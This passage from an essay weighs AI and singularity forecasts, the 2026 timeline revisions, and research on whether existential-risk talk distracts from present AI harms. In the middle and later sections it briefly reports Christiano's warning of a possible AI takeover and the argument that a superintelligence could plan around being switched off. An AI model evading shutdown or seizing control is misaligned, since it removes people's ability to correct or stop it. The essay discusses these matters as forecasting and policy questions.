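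Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected human-level AI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The only clear failure was the prediction that open-source models would fade, as the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. So far, Aschenbrenner has predicted the pace of AI progress fairly well but its spread badly.

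### Promises of decentralisation

Forecasters who expected technology to spread power have mostly done worse than Kurzweil. In an essay for IEET that refers to news from November 2009, McGill predicted that graphene would soon give computers chips of 6 to 10 gigahertz. McGill also thought there "just might" be enough computing power by 2013 or 2014 to run cheap robot workers, and expected that a robot would soon be able to do nearly any job in a factory. Most desktop chips in 2014 ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and no robot on sale could do that range of work. The words "just might" make the forecast about computing power hard to disprove, but McGill was bolder about companies, and predicted that large corporations would last years rather than decades. Seventeen years later, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are far larger. McGill also thought there might be no tyrants left after 20 years, a period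 that ends in about 2030.

Kevin Kelly mocked the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, but he was less cautious about what crowds would do. In 2005 he predicted that by 2015 the average person would produce a song, a book, a video, a blog and a computer program. The sociologist Schrape, in *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, quotes this as typical of its time. The forecast was clear but wrong. An average of one book per person would have required over seven billion books, and in 2015 more than half of humanity wasn't online.

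Vinge made forecasts of both kinds. In notes for a 2012 talk, he argued that networks with enough computer support for their members would make the public the most powerful intellectual player of 2013 to 2019. The claim fails the second test because there is no agreed way to rank intellectual players. If someone had to score it, "false" would be fairer, because although crowds did good work in those years, researchers at Google developed the transformer.

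The most careful forecast on this side is *Why the Best Days of Open Hardware are Yet to Come* (2011) by Andrew Huang. He designs open hardware, meaning devices whose plans anyone may copy and change. He argued that fast progress in chips had favoured large companies. If a small firm improves its product each year by 75% of its original performance, while standard chips double in performance every 18 months, the chips catch up after two years. Customers would do just as well to wait and buy an ordinary new computer. If chips double only every three years, the small firm stays ahead for almost nine years, which is long enough to build a business.

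Huang was forecasting 20 to 30 years ahead, so nobody can fully judge his forecast before 2031. But he listed signs to watch for, including slower chip progress, laptops that people keep for years, standard parts for phones and a return of repair. The first sign has appeared, at least in laptops. Apple's basic laptop chip had 16 billion transistors in 2020 and 28 billion in 2024, which means a doubling about every five years. Repair has been slower to return. Framework sells laptops that owners can mend and upgrade, but such laptops are still unusual.

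One of Huang's readers had doubted this part in 2011, pointing out that microwave ovens had stopped improving at least ten years earlier, yet people still threw broken ones away because half an hour of a repairer's time cost as much as a new oven. Slower improvement in chips also won't reduce the cost of getting a device approved for mobile networks, which another reader put at more than $40,000, even with a radio that was already certified.

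The two camps' forecasts also come closest to conflicting over chips. Kurzweil's forecast depends on the price of computing continuing to fall, while Huang's depends on chips improving more slowly. Vinge said in 1993 that hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not going to happen. Intel's clock speeds did stop rising in 2003, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and computing kept getting cheaper. Both forecasts could now come true if progress stalls in laptops but continues in data centres. That would help small hardware firms, but the strongest AI would still run on machines owned by others.

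Schrape's review covers promises of decentralisation from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a 1968 guide to tools for self-sufficient living, to blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Blockchain's promoters said that people would be able to trust one another without banks or other intermediaries. Schrape finds that none of the promises came true, and that a few technology companies now dominate the internet economy. Successive promoters wrongly assumed that everyone would behave like the first enthusiasts, and forgot how the previous promise had ended.

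Schrape uses a demanding standard, since the promises he reviews are about overturning economic power. Open source changed how the large software companies write software, and they now depend on it, but it didn't bring them down. A forecast that free tools would spread widely would have done well, but forecasts that power would spread with them did badly. Expecting the big companies of 2005 to keep growing would have been more accurate.

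| Forecast | Date or probability? | Can people judge it? | Better than a simple trend? | Would it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, superhuman intelligence in 2005–2030 | Yes | Barely | Not yet known | Hardly, over 25 years |
| Kurzweil, details of 2009 and 2019 | Yes | Mostly | Not shown | Yes, for businesses |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI in 2029 | Yes | Yes, with agreed tests | Not yet known | Yes |
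| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| McGill, for IEET, end of big corporations within years | Roughly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kelly, everyone an author by 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for publishers |
| Vinge, the public as strongest intellect in 2013–2019 | Yes | No | Probably not | Hardly |
| Huang, open hardware by 2031–2041 | Yes | Partly, by its early signs | Not yet known | Yes, for small firms |
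| Blockchain removes intermediaries | No | Partly | No | Yes |

No forecast in the table has yet passed all four tests. The singularity side has more forecasts that could still come true, partly because it chose later dates.

### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts made in 2026 range from months to decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone can submit forecasts on the website Metaculus. In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on automated AI research, according to the magazine Exame. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

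Several people revised their forecasts within two weeks of METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) responded with his own in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, which also described a warning from Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | When |
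|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | AI might take over from people | Within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Probably 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | The same | Less than 50% likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI beats top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% likely before 2028 |
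| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others, September | AI does research projects that take people months | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI passes a short list of tests, including an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "General" AI passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
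| Experts, spring | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, even within a single survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

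Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project requires AI to beat top experts, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute requires it only to beat a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues. The easier target should be met sooner, yet the institute's experts expect it more than 20 years after the project's optimists expect the harder one. The institute's experts answered before METR's report, but they would have to change their forecasts a great deal to close that gap. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

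Surveys of experts have other weaknesses. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine a survey that Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Only 31% of the people invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. Researchers who already take human-level AI seriously are more likely to answer a question about it. However, a well-known reason to ignore experts has turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had produced the 2012 paper's result, that AI experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

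### The November revisions

Lifland and colleagues had last updated their forecasts in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029, and less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR's estimates then implied a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which it had trailed at the start of the year.

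The project estimated a new date in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The project's full model simulates many possible futures. When Lifland and colleagues kept only those with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

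These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from the same company. They also depend heavily on the figure of 1.7. At the low end of METR's range, with overall progress only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's contribution would be about 1.24. Lifland and colleagues estimate 1.2 for May, so AI's contribution would have barely changed since then. When they made the model match both the May and November figures, its forecast moved later.

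An event the forecasters thought very unlikely seems to have happened within three months. They may have been unlucky, METR's estimate may be too high, or the model may be wrong. They looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions, which is a reason to treat its new dates with caution too. They were still right to change their forecasts, because ignoring such a surprise would have made them less useful than overreacting to it.

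Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing much the same thing in public. He advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they don't. That is good advice for anyone who can't tell which forecaster to trust, though a plan that covers both cases will take more resources.

Christiano's warning is harder to score. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until their safety and security are much better. The absence of a takeover by November 2027 won't show he was wrong, because he described a possibility. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, but their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If companies do pause, nobody will be able to score the forecast. When a warning passes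 the fourth test by persuading people to act, it can therefore become impossible to apply the second.

### Sceptics and the reading of history

Sceptics should face the same tests, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks does so willingly. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and a year later he began scoring them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has also given a rough date for AGI, about a decade away. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy in September 2026. He may be right, but his claim has no date, so he could keep making it however much the models improved.

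Some of the disagreement would continue even if everyone used the same definitions and gave dates. Fisher and Severini think people really disagree about three other things: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. They argue that people answer these questions based on how they interpret history.

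Kurzweil has long disagreed with the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data he used, about whether overall progress is exponential. Both accept that individual technologies follow an S-curve, growing quickly at first and levelling off near a ceiling. Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over as each old one slows, so overall progress stays exponential. Modis thinks overall progress is itself an S-curve, now somewhere near the middle. Early data can't easily settle this, because a standard S-curve at 10% of its ceiling still has 90% of its original percentage growth rate and so closely resembles an exponential.

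Both ways of reading history have produced bad forecasts. The American historian Henry Adams applied the growth pattern of coal production to technology and then to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to early figures on internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. His error was much smaller than Adams's, but he had an easier problem, because a percentage can't go above 100.

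Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never have complete answers. That seems too pessimistic about the pace of progress, which METR has now roughly measured inside one company. But they are right about predicting a date for superintelligence from one year of faster progress. A forecaster has to assume that the trend will last, and measurements from that year can't show that it will. They also warn that believing a forecast can help make it come true. For example, a company that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first.

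### Milestones instead of a singularity

Several forecasters have dealt with these problems by replacing the singularity with narrower events. In its November update, the AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder that could take over all the programming at an AI company, an AI researcher, and an AI expert at everything. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled research pace is another example. Milestones like these come before a singularity, and a forecaster who gets the first one wrong can correct the forecasts for later ones.

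The project's definition of an AI researcher still needs work because it depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers or all its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so judges would have to guess. A twofold acceleration is easier to measure, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is so close to two, and so uncertain, that Anthropic may already have reached this milestone.

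A forecaster could avoid most of this by settling in advance which index to use, who measures it, and how long the acceleration has to last. For example, they could predict that METR will find two companies improving their models at least twice as fast as in 2024, for the whole of 2027. People who believe in decentralisation could likewise predict that the best open-weight model will be less than six months behind the best closed one at the end of 2027, or that volunteers will by then have trained a model with a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run by a company. Each of these forecasts could be proved wrong, and a government could plan around any of them.

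The old word still adds a claim about how the milestones are connected. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean when they talk about AI "timelines":

- a system with particular abilities
- an effect on the physical world
- a point after which human decisions no longer matter
- AI research that runs without people
- a visible takeover
- the death of everyone

Milestones in AI ability could be decades apart, and some may never happen. People who expect a singularity in Good's sense think the milestones will come close together, because they expect AI that takes over AI research to soon produce AI that can do everything else. Mowshowitz believes this, although he accepts that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one exact moment.

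Forecasters can test that claim too, by predicting how many months will separate two milestones. If AI took over AI research in 2027 but still couldn't do most office work in 2037, those who forecast the first milestone would have been right even though there had been no singularity.

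## Whether talk of a singularity draws attention from present problems

Even an accurate forecast of a singularity could do harm if it led people to neglect present problems. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar complaint. It argued that picturing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Before ChatGPT's release, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence took attention from more pressing issues.

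"Distraction" could mean any of three things:

- The public worries less about the harm AI is doing now.
- Money and policy effort go elsewhere.
- People become passive while they wait for a machine to save them.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a ministry might reassign the staff who check software for bias even though voters worry about biased software as much as ever.

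Most of the research is about existential risk, which in this debate usually means the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. This overlaps with the singularity because an intelligence explosion is one of the standard accounts of how that could happen. But Kurzweil's view of the singularity is hopeful, and hope might distract people differently than fear does.

### Whether the public worries less

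The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, each with different participants, 10,800 in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

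Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate risks, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences between groups would come from the content rather than the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

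In the third experiment, people, even those who had just read about the end of humanity, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The table gives the changes in average ratings that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the headlines about existential risk.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
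|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 below them were clearly significant. So the headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm.

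The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the critics would predict and which only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But the third experiment had no British participants, and people rated every statement instead of one picked at random from each category, so it wasn't an exact repeat.

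The experiments are good evidence that reading about doom doesn't immediately make people less concerned about bias or job losses, but they can't show the effect of years of such reading. The control group had also lived through the alarming headlines of 2023. If those headlines had already lowered everyone's concern about these problems, a comparison between groups would miss it.

Ratings also don't make people choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten but has limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank outcomes, which would force a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

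In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes makes the suitably qualified claim that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as disproving the whole charge of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, interprets them more carefully, concluding that they are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

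### Whether money and policy go elsewhere

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out how talk of existential risk is supposed to affect institutions. They rebuild the critics' argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts, and begin with four effects that such talk is said to have:

1. AI attracts more hype and investment.
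2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The next premise in the argument is that these effects, if they happen, distract from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

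The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment in a year, to $25.2 billion. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. AI companies also talk about present harms when their reputation is at stake. Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

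These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that the critics are wrong. One governor's decisions don't show what other legislators would otherwise have done with the time they spent on extinction. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because tobacco companies didn't warn that their product might kill everyone. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and so isn't a neutral judge of the critics' case.

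Swoboda and colleagues are more persuasive about the final premise. Attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its others, so the two concerns may grow together. They concede that some choices conflict. For example, someone worried about discrimination might pay to clean up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider a waste.

Counts of news stories, laws and grants can show whether present harms have lost attention. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to classify the risks described in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Even if every article that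 mentioned existential risk had taken the place of one that didn't, the displaced articles would have added only about 8% to the number that didn't mention it.

That ceiling is rough because the model often chose different categories from human coders, paywalls kept many articles out of the sample, and a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 30. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.86% of articles, so some present harms get very little coverage. But coverage of existential risk can hardly be the reason, since stories about jobs and elections take up much more space.

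In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 American federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents gave more attention to security, reliability and failures of governance than to most social, economic and environmental risks. This doesn't clearly support the critics, because secure and reliable software matters to a hospital today as much as to anyone who fears a superintelligence.

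The neglected topics are also a mix of present problems and concerns about a singularity. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same archive of documents, lists the five risks that the fewest documents cover. Two of them, environmental harm and the devaluing of human work and culture, are familiar complaints about present AI. The others are the concentration of power, the interaction of many AI systems, and the welfare and rights of AI itself. People who expect a singularity worry about all three, so their concerns don't seem to dominate the policy agenda.

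A forum analysis, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, offers a better explanation. It found that governance texts scored highest on alignment and control, the work of making AI do what people intend, though the average text barely did more than mention even this subject. AI laboratories already do this work, so a rule about it is easy to write. Helping displaced workers would require labour ministries, schools and welfare offices to act together. On this account, present harms get less attention because they are harder to deal with, and would even if nobody had heard of the singularity.

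A count at one date can't show whether talk of extinction reduced attention to present problems. Hung and colleagues' documents go back to 2020, so a researcher could check whether the share about jobs or discrimination fell after such talk increased sharply in spring 2023. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier could also have caused any change, but the comparison would still be better than the existing evidence.

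The evidence on money is even thinner, and there seems to be no systematic study of whether funders have moved grants from present harms to distant ones. A few individual grants suggest they haven't. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations take months to decide on grants, and the League might have received more if the risk of extinction hadn't been in the news.

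Nearly all of this evidence also predates the summer of 2026, when the heads of AI companies began saying that the singularity had arrived. These studies therefore can't show whether officials have since dropped other work to prepare for it.

### Whether people wait for a saviour

No study appears to have directly tested whether hoping for a singularity makes people passive. McGill complained that people would rather wait for a saviour than improve the world themselves, but gave no evidence that waiting stopped anyone from acting.

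In the closest research, which is about fear, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public campaigns. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This suggests that talk of extinction is a poor way to get people to act, but not that it makes them do less than they otherwise would.

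Researchers could easily test the claim by showing some people a confident prediction that AI will soon cure cancer or stop climate change, showing others an unrelated article, and then letting everyone donate part of their payment to a charity working on that problem. Hoes and Gilardi ran partly similar experiments, in which one group read hopeful headlines and some participants could sign a petition for responsible AI development. But a person who expects AI to cure cancer might gladly sign that petition while giving nothing to cancer research.

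### Whether present problems distract from preparation

People who take the singularity seriously can make the opposite charge, that a society absorbed in chatbots and deepfakes may be unprepared for something much bigger. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a version of this argument against Nature's editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

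Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price thinks *Nature* was similarly reckless to dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise.

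Like Chalmers's argument about small chances, this principle would apply to any imagined disaster that was large enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to something like extinction. Price's answer is fair, but his principle only establishes when a danger deserves attention. How much to spend on it depends on whether the spending would help.

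Others think people can react when the danger becomes visible, for instance by refusing to give AI control of weapons or by switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this would work against a superintelligence, which could plan around such measures, and they share Shapira's worry that there would be no second attempt. This is a reason to prepare early, if useful preparation is possible.

The claim that concern about present problems distracts people from preparing for a singularity has no better evidence than the claim that talk of a singularity distracts them from present problems. If worrying about extinction doesn't stop people worrying about bias, there is little reason to assume that worrying about bias stops them preparing for a singularity. The two concerns compete more clearly when an organisation has a fixed number of staff.

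### When preparation is worth the cost

Suppose a government has ten analysts who check whether its software treats benefit claimants fairly. Moving them to prepare for a sudden acceleration in AI would lose 10 units of value a year. If the acceleration came that year, their preparation would save 500 units. The move is worthwhile if the yearly probability of the acceleration is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2%.

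That assumes the preparation works. If it works only one time in ten, the expected saving falls to 50 units, and the event has to be more than 20% likely each year to justify moving the analysts. If it works one time in a hundred, the expected saving is 5 units, so the analysts should stay where they are even if the event is certain.

The loss is smaller if the new work also helps with present problems. If the analysts audit AI companies and catch enough unfair software to keep 8 of the 10 units, the government gives up only 2.

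| Near-term benefit kept | Break-even probability if preparation always works | If it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% a year | 20% a year |
| 5 of 10 units | 1% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 units | 0.4% | 4% |
| All 10 units | Any chance above zero | Any chance above zero |

Preparation may also stay useful beyond the year in which it is done. If one year of the analysts' work stayed useful for five, the event would need only a 2% chance of happening within those five years, or about 0.4% a year. Five years could be an overestimate, because plans for AI may go out of date much faster than flood defences do.

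The units are invented, but the example shows why better forecasts wouldn't end the argument. Even experts who expect AGI around 2050 imply a chance of very roughly 2% a year, if spread evenly, and AGI could arrive without an emergency. Someone could accept that figure and still reasonably refuse to move the analysts, because nobody knows how often this kind of preparation works. Moving one analyst first would help test it while taking little from other work, and the first analyst moved would probably do more good than the tenth.

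The bottom rows of the table explain the appeal of measures that serve both ends. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Outside audits are a plausible example, because an inspector with access to a company's records could look for both discrimination and signs that AI is speeding up research, though these are different jobs. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that journalists helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and problems with COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. They cite a proposal to include journalists in audits because of their access to affected communities. METR's researchers at Anthropic had different skills and were measuring the pace of research. A government that wants audits to keep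 8 of its 10 units will have to request and pay for both kinds of inspection.
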